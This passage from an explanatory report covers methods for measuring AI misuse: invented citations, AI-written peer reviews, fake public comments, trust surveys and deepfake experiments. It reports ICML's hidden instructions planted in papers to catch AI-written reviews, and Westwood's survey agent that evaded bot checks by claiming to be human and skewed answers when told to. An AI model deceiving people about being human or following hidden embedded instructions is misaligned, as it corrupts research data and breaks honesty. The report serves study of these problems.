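Researchers who count invented references in scientific papers can process every paper in a collection, which gives them a complete denominator that researchers who study courts lack. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked every paper in four large archives for references that match no known publication.

A real reference can also fail to match, because authors make typing errors and no index contains every obscure report. The study therefore estimated how far the share of unmatched references exceeded the level expected without chatbots. For example, if 5.0% of references failed to match before chatbots and 5.4% do now, the estimate would be 0.4%. For August 2025, the study estimated that invented references made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site used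 mainly by social scientists and lawyers. It projected 146,932 invented references across the four archives in 2025.

This method doesn't require a confession or a judge's finding, but it depends on the assumption that ordinary errors would have stayed at their old level. It can't show which particular references are fake, so it can't support a complaint against an author.

A small share of invented references can affect many papers. If each paper had 40 references and 0.39% of all references were invented and distributed at random, about 14% of papers would contain at least one. The real figure is presumably lower, because a careless author is likely to include several, but the study found that the invented references were spread thinly across many papers.

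Many of the affected papers on these sites have not yet been peer reviewed, so the figures mostly measure what authors do. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) provides evidence about review. It examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of these came from EMNLP 2025, which had accepted more than 100 of them for its main programme or companion volume. Reviewers had approved those papers without catching the invented references. They may not have broken any rule, since few journals or conferences expect reviewers to look up every reference.

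### Estimating how much of a set of reviews AI wrote

A peer review often cites nothing, so there may be no reference to look up. Liang and colleagues, in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), estimated the use of AI from reviewers' vocabulary instead. They treated a large set of reviews as a mixture of human and machine-written text:

observed text = (1 − *a*) × human text + *a* × machine text

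Here *a* is the share of the text that AI wrote or substantially rewrote. To estimate it, they first measured how often particular words appear in reviews from before ChatGPT, and then how often they appear in reviews that they had a language model write. For any sentence *x*, this gives a probability *P*(*x*) that a human would produce it and a probability *Q*(*x*) that the model would. They then chose the value of *a* that makes the whole set of new reviews most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In symbols, they maximised

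L(*a*) = Σ log[(1 − *a*)*P*(*x*) + *a* *Q*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences.

With a single word, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 20 of every 1,000 machine sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in this year's reviews, and *a* is the share of those sentences written by machine, then (1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × 20 = 3, so *a* is 2/19, or about 10.5%. The real method combines many words, which makes the estimate much more stable. Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures they had made with known shares of machine text, and their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true share.

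"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" (2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the text of reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference. Estimates for three other conferences in 2023 ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%, while reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no clear sign of AI use. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they cover about the first year after ChatGPT appeared.

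The method has since become harder to apply. Newer models write differently, so researchers have to estimate *Q* again for each one. People also pick up words from the AI text they read. If human reviewers have started to write "commendable" more often, the method will count some of their sentences as machine-written.

The choice of unit also affects the result. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona et al., 2024) used a commercial detector that classifies whole reviews and concluded that AI had assisted with at least 15.8% of the same ICLR 2024 reviews. Both results could be right, because if AI wrote two thirds of the text in 15.8% of the reviews, it would have written about 10.5% of the text overall.

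In November 2025, the detection company Pangram Labs scanned roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. It classified 21% as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. The 21% is a share of reviews, while the 10.6% for 2024 is a share of text, so the difference between them does not measure growth in AI use. Use has almost certainly grown, though, because if 21% of reviews were entirely AI-generated and many others partly so, the AI-generated share of text would be well above 10.6% unless those reviews were unusually short.

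### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Any detector misses some machine-written reviews and wrongly flags some human ones. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written reviews that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human reviews that it correctly leaves alone. If *t* is the true share of machine-written reviews, then

flagged share = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

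The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for *t* gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of a journal's reviews. The true share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or 8.2%.

The estimate depends heavily on specificity, because most reviews are human and even a low error rate produces many false flags. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the true share would be 6.0%. At 0.88 it would be zero, since false flags alone would account for the whole 12%. Detector companies usually measure specificity on text from before ChatGPT. It could be lower for current reviewers, who may write differently or use AI only to correct their grammar.

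A corrected share can be accurate even when many individual flags are wrong. In a journal with 1,000 reviews, the detector in this example would flag 120, of which about 74 would be machine-written and 46 human. An editor could fairly report that AI wrote around 8% of the reviews, but disciplining everyone flagged would punish 46 innocent people.

The correction to the ICLR 2026 figure is probably modest. Pangram also ran its detector on ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT and reported almost no false flags in the "entirely AI-generated" category. If the detector had perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.90, the true share would be 23%, compared with the 21% flagged. If its specificity on current reviews were 0.95 instead, the true share would be 19%. An organisation with no financial stake in the detector could narrow this range by testing it on reviews whose authorship is known.

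### When a machine-written review is a breach

Even a perfect estimate of how much text is machine-written would not show how many breaches occurred. A reviewer might read a paper closely, make notes in Portuguese and have a chatbot turn them into fluent English. Another might skim the abstract and write three vague paragraphs by hand. The estimate would include only the first review, although the second reviewer has done more harm to peer review.

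What counts as a breach depends on the rules. The organisers of ICLR 2026 let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. A reviewer who submitted a review written entirely by a chatbot without reading it would have broken those rules, but a detector can't distinguish such a review from one where the reviewer disclosed using AI to help with wording. Some journals forbid reviewers to upload a confidential manuscript to a chatbot. If a reviewer does so and then writes the review without AI, the text will show no trace of the breach.

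In 2026 another machine learning conference, ICML, counted breaches directly. Some of its reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all. The organisers put instructions in the papers, invisible to human readers, that told any AI system to include certain unusual phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would unknowingly submit those phrases. The conference rejected 497 papers whose authors included reviewers caught in this way. Dividing the number of violations by the number of reviews written under the no-AI rule gives a breach rate. False positives must have been very rare, since hardly anyone would write the planted phrases by chance. The method misses reviewers who rewrote the chatbot's answer, so its count is a minimum.

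Some evidence suggests that AI use can change decisions. Latona and colleagues found that papers close to the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if one of their reviews was AI-assisted than if none was. They compared similar papers but could not assign reviews at random, so the papers may have differed in unmeasured ways.

### Fake comments before and after modern AI

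The largest known corruption of a public consultation did not require modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. In a 2021 report, *Fake Comments*, the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them, about 80%, were fake.

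About 8.5 million of these came from a campaign that broadband companies funded to support repeal. The companies' contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters, often by offering prizes to people who filled in an online form, but in most cases they made up the responses and attached real people's names. A 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules, using names generated by software.

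This count has a clear numerator and denominator because investigators could demand the contractors' records. Outside researchers had noticed suspicious patterns much earlier, including a large group of comments that followed one template with synonyms swapped in. But ordinary form-letter campaigns also repeat wording, so to identify fraud, the investigators had to establish whether the people named had agreed to take part.

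Documented campaigns with modern AI have been much smaller. In 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 emails against a proposal to phase out gas heaters, and its board narrowly rejected the proposal. The Los Angeles Times reported in February 2026 that a consultant had run the campaign through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to help generate messages to officials. The regulator's staff had contacted a few of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had sent nothing. Nobody knows how many of the other emails were genuine, or whether the campaign affected the vote.

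In Australia, the Guardian reported in 2025 that a group opposed to renewable energy projects had used AI to help write submissions to public inquiries, some of which cited scientific articles that don't exist. The group submitted them under its own name, so it didn't impersonate anyone. As in the courts, the breach was citing sources that don't exist, and officials could detect it by looking up the references.

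The FCC figures suggest that mass deception was already possible without AI. One student with a simple program produced several hundred times as many comments as the whole Los Angeles campaign. AI mostly makes fake comments harder to detect. Officials could find many of the 2017 fakes by searching for repeated phrases, but a chatbot can give every comment its own wording, and even a plausible personal story, at almost no cost.

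A ministry could still get a reasonable estimate of the share of false comments by contacting the people named on them. Suppose officials write to a random sample of 400 of the people named on the lobbying firm's 10,000 comments, and 300 reply, of whom 60 say they never sent one. The share of false comments among those who replied is 20%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The 100 who didn't reply add more uncertainty than that. The share in the whole sample would be 15% if all of them had sent their comments, and 40% if none had.

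Even the low end of that range would show a serious breach, and the check doesn't require anyone to judge whether AI wrote the comments. It would work less well for comments under invented names, because nobody would be there to answer the letters. A ministry that got very few replies would have reason to suspect invented names, although real people also ignore letters from ministries.

### Machine-written letters to legislators

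Kreps and Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators treat AI-written emails differently from human-written ones. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), they sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. The emails took positions on six issues, including gun control, health care and schools. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the rest.

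Researchers could not see whether legislators or their assistants recognised machine-written emails, so they compared how often AI-written and human-written emails got replies. If legislators' offices could spot the AI emails and thought them not worth answering, those emails should have received far fewer replies, but their reply rate was only about 2 percentage points lower. On three of the issues the difference was not statistically significant, and on the other three the reply rate for AI emails was lower by an average of about 4 points.

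Because Kreps and Kriner randomly assigned the emails to legislators, the small gap very probably reflects the emails themselves. The meaning of a reply is less certain. An office might answer every message that appears to come from a voter, even if staff find it suspicious, because ignoring a real voter is worse than answering a fake one. A reply also doesn't show that the email affected how anyone voted. The experiment does show that AI-written letters could get past whatever checks these offices had and take up staff time. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

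A legislature that wants to know how many of its letters are fake therefore cannot rely on its staff to notice them. It would have to ask a random sample of the apparent senders whether they sent them, as the ministry can do with its comments.

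## What trust surveys can and cannot show

Counts of invented precedents or fake comments measure breaches inside an institution, but not whether people outside it have lost confidence. Pollsters have asked about confidence in institutions since the 1970s. Their surveys can detect a large change in trust, but they are much worse at detecting a small change or explaining why trust changed. AI agents can now answer some of these surveys while posing as people.

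### How pollsters ask about trust

In the OECD's Trust Survey, people rate how much they trust each institution from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) counts 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or no trust. The polling company Gallup telephones Americans and asks whether they have "a great deal, quite a lot, some, or very little" confidence in each institution. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) combines the first two answers in its headline figure.

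Survey results depend heavily on which answers count as trust. In June 2026, Gallup found that 27% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Supreme Court, and another 32% had "some". Counting "some" as confidence would raise the figure to 59%. For the same reason, the OECD's figure of 54% for courts doesn't show that people in its member countries trust their courts twice as much as Americans do.

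In 2017 the OECD published guidelines for national statistical offices on collecting and analysing trust data, with model sets of questions. Keeping the wording the same from one survey to the next can be difficult in practice. In 2021 many people in Japan gave a neutral answer or none when asked about the "central government", so the OECD used a term closer to "national administrative bodies" in 2025. Measured trust rose by 22 points. Trust in Japanese local government also rose, by 12 points, so the new wording may explain only part of the increase, and nobody can tell how much.

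### Courts, government, media and science

The latest Trust Survey covered 33 OECD countries, mostly between September and November 2025. The United States did not take part, so the table pairs the survey's averages with the closest American figures from Gallup. Gallup's June 2022 poll was its last June poll before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Institution | OECD average, 2025 | Closest Gallup item | June 2022 | June 2026 |
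|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | 54% | Supreme Court | 25% | 27% |
| Courts | 54% | Criminal justice system | 14% | 17% |
| National government | 40% | Presidency | 23% | 27% |
| National parliament | 37% | Congress | 7% | 9% |
| News media | 40% | Newspapers | 16% | 17% |
| News media | 40% | Television news | 11% | 14% |
| Science | Not asked | Higher education | Not asked | 38% |

Americans' confidence in institutions is very low by historical standards. It averages 27% across the 14 institutions that Gallup has tracked since 1993, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026). But most of the decline came before modern chatbots. Confidence in the Supreme Court fell from 50% in 1998 to 25% in June 2022, and confidence in television news fell from 34% to 11%. None of the American figures in the table is lower now than in 2022, though most of the increases are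 small enough to be due to chance.

Other countries show no general collapse either. The OECD found that in countries that took part in every wave of its survey from 2021 to 2025, trust in courts rose by about one point between each wave. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) reports that median confidence in courts and elections is higher than it was 20 years ago. AI misuse may still have done damage, because trust might have risen further without it, but these surveys don't support the claim that AI has already destroyed public trust in courts.

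Neither survey includes a question about science. Gallup's figures for higher education (38%) and the medical system (28%) are poor substitutes, since people may judge universities and hospitals by what they charge.

These questions also don't identify AI as a cause. Gallup asks how much confidence people have, but not why. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers how people view their governments' own use of AI. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that more than four in ten people think this use could improve services or reduce costs, while fewer are confident that governments will ensure proper safeguards. Someone could hold either view without having heard of a fake recording or an invented legal precedent. Asking people directly whether AI misuse has lowered their trust would help a little, but they may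 not know what changed their minds.

### What a single answer mixes together

A person who gives the courts 3 out of 10 may think that judges are incompetent, that they are corrupt, or that the wrong party appointed them. Fabricated filings mainly affect the first two beliefs, but all three produce the same score. A briefing from King's College London calls this a general weakness of trust surveys, which typically treat a complex relationship as one-dimensional. It also warns that low trust in a survey may reflect a "culture of suspicion" rather than a crisis in how people behave. For example, people who say they distrust the courts may still obey court rulings.

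Party loyalty has an especially strong effect on trust in the United States. In June 2026, Gallup found that 52% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats had confidence in the Supreme Court. For the presidency, the figures were 74% and 4%. If the White House changed hands and the two parties swapped views, the national total might hardly move even though most of their supporters had changed their answers. The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* concludes that American trust is dividing by party, place and economic security rather than simply disappearing. Partisanship also matters elsewhere. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) finds that the two factors most strongly linked to trust are partisanship and whether people feel they have a say in politics.

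Survey researchers distinguish reliability (getting consistent answers) from validity (measuring the intended thing). *The accuracy of measures of institutional trust in household surveys* notes that validity is harder to test. One method is to check whether trust correlates as expected with other social and economic measures across countries. For instance, trust in courts should presumably be lower where judges take bribes. But a survey measure that passed this test would still not show that a three-point fall in one country reflected how its courts behaved.

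Surveys also can't show whether an institution deserved the trust it lost. The OECD cites Eurobarometer polls in which trust in the Greek government fell from over 50% in 2004 to 7% in 2012, during a severe economic depression. The economy has since recovered and the government has modernised much of its administration, yet in the OECD's own survey, trust fell again, from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. The OECD suggests that public opinion may lag behind real improvements. Greeks may also be judging their government on matters that the OECD's indicators leave out.

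The OECD describes its Trust Survey as a complement to measures of how well governments perform. For AI misuse, the obvious measure to pair with it is a count of procedural breaches, such as court filings that cite invented precedents. If trust in courts fell while the share of such filings held steady, the public might be reacting to news coverage. If trust fell and the share rose, the loss of trust would be easier to justify, but the survey would still not prove that the filings caused it.

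### How many people a survey needs

A survey of 1,000 people differs from the whole population by chance, and a comparison of two surveys contains the chance error of both. If *p* is the share who trust an institution and *n* is the number of people in each wave, the 95% margin of error for the change is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If two surveys each sample 1,000 people and about 50% express trust, the margin of error for the change between them is 1.96 × √0.0005, or about 4.4 percentage points. A fall from 50% to 47% could therefore easily be due to chance. This calculation assumes simple random samples, so real margins are usually wider. Gallup gives a margin of 4 points for one wave of 1,001 people, after accounting for weighting the sample to match the population. The margin for a change between two such waves would be about 5.7 points.

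A researcher planning a survey also needs to decide how often it should detect a real change. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that it would succeed four times out of five. To detect a change of size *d*, each wave needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where 0.84 is the value that gives 80% power. For a one-point fall from about 50%, this is 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,000 people per wave. A two-point fall needs about 9,800 and a five-point fall about 1,600.

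A diffuse harm could plausibly lower trust in an institution by one percentage point. If 5% of the public heard about legal precedents invented by AI and a fifth of them stopped trusting the courts as a result, trust would fall by that much. In a country with 250 million adults, that is 2.5 million people, and an ordinary poll would probably miss the change.

Combining countries helps somewhat. Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* reports that 2,004 people took part there in 2025. If all 29 countries in both of the latest OECD waves had samples of that size, each wave would include about 58,000 people, enough on paper to detect a one-point change in their average. But most of these samples are not random, because the OECD mainly uses online surveys that fill quotas for different groups. This calculation does not cover errors that arise because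 people who choose to take part differ from those who don't.

### Linking a change in trust to AI misuse

A large enough survey could show that trust had fallen, but not that AI misuse caused the fall. In the 2025 Trust Survey, 52% of people named inflation among their country's three biggest problems. If prices rose in the same year that newspapers reported a wave of fake citations, either could have lowered trust.

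The OECD uses a statistical decomposition to estimate how much of a change in trust goes along with changes in other survey answers. Views of how government makes complex decisions account for the largest share. However, the same people answer both sets of questions, so someone who has already lost trust in the government may rate its decisions lower for that reason. The analysis therefore finds associations rather than causes. It also does not include AI misuse among the factors it considers.

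A stronger design is difference-in-differences. It compares places where people had high exposure to AI misuse with places where they had little:

estimated effect = (change where exposure was high) − (change where exposure was low)

Suppose a series of invented precedents receives heavy local coverage in some regions but not others. Trust in courts falls from 56% to 50% in the regions with heavy coverage and from 54% to 51% in the rest. The estimated effect of the coverage is −6 − (−3), or −3 points. The effects of inflation and other national causes cancel out if they are equal in both groups.

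The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that trust would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the misuse. Earlier surveys can make this more believable by showing that trust in the two groups used to change together, but they can't prove it. Regions with more reported cases might also have more journalists covering the courts, or more political conflict over judges, and either could affect trust on its own. Incident counts are a weak measure of exposure because they partly reflect how much journalists look for cases.

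Sampling error is also larger because the calculation uses four samples. With 1,000 people in each, the margin of error is about 6.2 points, so the three-point effect in the example could not be distinguished from zero. Detecting a one-point effect with 80% power would take about 78,000 people in each sample, or more than 300,000 altogether.

A researcher could instead compare two institutions in the same country, using one to estimate how trust in the other would otherwise have changed. The result can depend almost entirely on which institution is used as the comparison. In the OECD figures for the United Kingdom, trust in courts fell from 62% in 2023 to 55% in 2025, the year of the High Court's *Ayinde* judgment on false citations. Trust in the police fell by four points, so using the police as the comparison gives an apparent effect of −3 points. Using the national civil service, where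 trust fell by six points, gives −1, and using the national government, where it rose by four, gives −11. Trust in the British news media rose from 19% to 37%, a jump so large that it may partly reflect a change in how pollsters conducted the survey.

If almost everyone in a country hears the same fake recording before an election, few unexposed people are left for comparison. Comparing people who heard it often with people who heard it once would measure only the effect of the extra exposure. If trust fell by five points in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero, even if the recording caused the drop. Researchers could compare the country with others, but those have different elections, economies and scandals. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees the material, but the exposure is usually brief.

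### AI agents that answer surveys

AI misuse can also corrupt the surveys that researchers would use to measure its effects. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent that completes online surveys while pretending to be a particular person. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. When instructed to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was an AI, it always typed 17.

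The agent could also push a result in a chosen direction. Asked about the 2028 presidential election, it picked the Republican in 38.3% of trials. This rose to 97.3% when it was instructed to favour Republicans and fell to 1% when it was instructed to favour Democrats. The party membership it reported hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the balance of parties in the sample would have seen nothing unusual.

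A saboteur would not need many such answers. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses per poll would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Trust surveys are just as sensitive. If 500 out of 1,000 people say they trust the courts, adding 20 false answers of "no trust" lowers the share from 50% to 500 ÷ 1,020, or 49%. A survey needs 39,000 genuine respondents per wave to detect a real fall of that size.

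Several survey researchers think that Westwood overstated the danger. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey from a link someone gives them, and agents that remain undetected in a survey company's panel. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey from a link. A panel company also checks devices and keeps a history of each member's answers. They also object that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so nobody could reproduce the central result. PNAS, which published Westwood's study, rejected their reply. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, and another used to advise it.

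A saboteur can't choose which members of a survey panel a company invites. If a panel has 100,000 members and the company invites 1,000 at random, someone who wants 20 fake respondents in one survey needs about 2,000 fake accounts. Keeping that many accounts active without detection is much harder than passing an attention check. Surveys that anyone can join don't have this protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an online survey for which researchers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

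### How many answers come from AI

Estimates of automated survey responses vary widely by platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks. The flagged answers were poor, while the AI agents that the researchers tested did better than humans on nearly every measure, so the flagged answers probably came from older kinds of bots. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outsiders test its detector.

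Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person, which makes *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* the best check so far for AI agents answering surveys. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five most effective tests. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. The Prolific rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate. Some of those who failed online may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text.

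The suspected AI answers also changed a result. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person, but after they removed the suspected AI answers, the difference was no longer significant.

Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. One designer who had full knowledge of the tests built an agent that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. They consider such agents unlikely on real platforms because they would lose money. That argument works for people who fake answers to earn a living, but it is less reassuring about a government or campaign that wants to change a result, because 20 such responses would cost only about $125, plus whatever it took to get the accounts into the sample.

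People who answer carelessly or dishonestly may still be a larger problem for surveys than AI. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a survey of 11,114 Americans that the Pew Research Center carried out in November 2024. Of these, 18% claimed at least one thing that was almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station. Only about 1% of the written answers were probably by AI, although subtler ones may have gone undetected and AI agents have improved greatly since then. Trying to remove bogus answers can also make the data worse. When Pew kept only people it could match to voter records, it lost many genuine respondents, and the share who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, a sign of careless answering, rose from 7% to 12%.

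Some companies openly use AI to simulate public opinion. Under its new code of ethics, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) does not regard AI-generated responses as research participants and reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from humans. This should make simulated polls easier to recognise, but it does nothing to stop people from secretly submitting false answers.

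Surveys are much safer from fake answers if pollsters choose people at random and contact them offline. Mercer considers such polls generally immune to bogus respondents, and Westwood thinks that samples of random telephone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune to AI agents. Gallup's confidence poll uses random telephone numbers, whereas most of the OECD's samples come from online quotas and are more exposed. But reaching 39,000 people by telephone or post for each wave would be much more expensive than surveying them online. One compromise is to run a small random survey offline alongside a large online one. If the two began to diverge by more than their margins of error, the pollster would have reason to suspect the online answers before concluding that trust in the courts had changed.

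## Experiments on fake content and trust

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether fake content changes trust, because researchers randomly choose who sees a fake or a warning and who sees something harmless.

In experiments on fake content, some researchers ask whether people believe a particular claim, and others ask how much people trust a source, such as a newspaper or a social media platform. Few ask about trust in an institution, such as the courts or the press as a whole. A fake recording can mislead voters about a candidate without changing their view of elections, and it can make people suspicious of genuine recordings even if nobody believes it.

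Researchers often report results in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers ordinarily vary:

effect = (average in treated group − average in comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.05 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, and an effect of 0.36 would move them to the 64th.

### A deepfake that confused more people than it fooled

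*Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an experiment, published in 2020, in which Vaccari and Chadwick tested a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama on 2,005 people in Britain. In the video, Obama appears to insult Donald Trump crudely, and then a split screen reveals that a comedian is supplying the voice. Two groups saw short versions that ended before the reveal, and a third saw the whole video. The researchers then asked everyone whether Obama had ever used the insult about Trump.

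The shortened versions did not produce more false belief. Between 15% and 17% of each group answered yes, including the group that saw the reveal. But about 36% of those who saw a shortened version said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the whole video.

The link to trust is weaker than the title suggests. The survey asked about political news on social media rather than all news media, with four possible answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". Vaccari and Chadwick estimated the effect that passed through uncertainty by multiplying two numbers:

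indirect effect = (rise in uncertainty) × (difference in trust between uncertain people and others)

The shortened versions raised uncertainty by 8.5 percentage points, and uncertain people scored 0.175 points lower on trust. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.015 points on the four-point scale. The remaining effect of the videos was a rise of 0.005 points, which leaves an overall fall of 0.010, far too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could randomly assign the videos but not people's uncertainty. They accounted for how much people had trusted social media news beforehand, but people who answer "don't know" may differ in other ways.

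Deepfake videos may also add less harm than many people fear. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments with 5,724 Americans in late 2020. Deepfakes made people think worse of the politician they showed, but so did other fake news and traditional attack adverts. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* covers more recent experiments in the United States and the Netherlands, which found that a deepfake could damage its target even among viewers who recognised it as fake. This damage to a politician's reputation doesn't show that anyone lost trust in elections or parliament.

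### The liar's dividend

If people are unsure what is real, someone facing a true accusation can try calling it fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether this helps politicians. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an embarrassing or insensitive remark. Some then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as false and misleading.

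The response either suggested that nobody can know what is true any more, or blamed political opponents and urged supporters to rally round. The researchers expected the first approach to work best on people in the political middle and the second on the politician's own side, but both worked fairly broadly.

Among participants who read about the scandal, claims of uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.24 in an exact repeat. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.15 and 0.21, respectively. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

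The lie was much less effective against video evidence. When participants had watched the politician make the remark, appealing to uncertainty did not raise support in either experiment. Blaming opponents did not raise support in the first experiment but raised it by 0.14 standard deviations in the repeat. Schiff and colleagues had predicted a smaller benefit against video because people think video is harder to fake. That belief was more reasonable in 2022 than it is now. If viewers have since come to doubt video as readily as text, politicians may be able to dismiss recordings that would have ended their careers a few years ago.

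The false claims did not generally reduce trust in the media, measured by asking people whether they trusted the media and thought it reported fairly. Their effect on belief in the scandal was mixed. The damage was therefore mainly to accountability, since voters were less likely to hold a politician responsible for something that really happened, and a trust survey would not detect that.

It is less clear how much of the benefit depends on fakes. Schiff and colleagues also found that claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing and at least as well as a plain denial. If a plain denial works about as well, part of the dividend is the ordinary benefit of lying. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would have to vary how many deepfakes people had seen or heard about beforehand, then compare how well the same false excuse worked in each group.

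Suspicion of a genuine video can matter even if no politician encourages it. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* recounts how people in Gabon suspected that an official video of their president was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as one reason. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation. But Gabon's politics were already unstable, and nobody can tell whether the soldiers would have acted anyway.

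### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested whether warnings alone could create this sort of suspicion. Their two-sentence warning told people that computer scientists were worried about deepfakes and that a computer could now make someone appear to say things they had never said.

In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version, each with or without the warning above it. On a seven-point scale, the warning increased belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points among people who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those who saw the real recording. A useful warning would have increased that belief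 much more for the deepfake than for the real recording.

The second experiment used only a real video. It showed Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising in 2002 to protect abortion rights, an unusual position for his party. Among 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican, the warning increased belief that the video was fake by 0.26 points and raised the share who thought it was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. People who saw the warning were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

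An indiscriminate warning does the most damage when fakes are rare. Suppose ten of every 1,000 political videos are fake, and a warning makes viewers suspect an extra 10% of real and fake videos alike. They will suspect one more fake and 99 more real videos. Even if half of the 1,000 videos were fake, half of the 100 extra videos they suspected would be real.

These results mostly concern whether people believed one video, minutes after they saw a warning directly above it. Ternovski and colleagues did not test how long the suspicion lasts, and they caution that other ways of informing people may work better. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that both written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Teaching people to recognise fakes may work better than a bare warning because it shows them what to look for instead of only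 giving them a reason to worry.

Corrections after the fact may also be safer than general warnings. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* tested both against a misleading article written by AI. A warning about AI as a source lowered trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, so measuring trust alone would have made the warning look effective. Correcting the article's content did reduce its influence, but only the warning and correction together eliminated it.

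### A newspaper quiz that lowered trust and raised readership

Most of these experiments measured what people said, but Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) also tracked participants' behavior in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. Working with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper, they recruited 17,199 of its readers in February and March 2025, about 94% of them subscribers.

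Half the readers took a quiz in which they tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. The others had to name the countries where similar pictures were taken. The first quiz was meant to be humbling, and readers got only 28% of its questions right, compared with 88% for the second.

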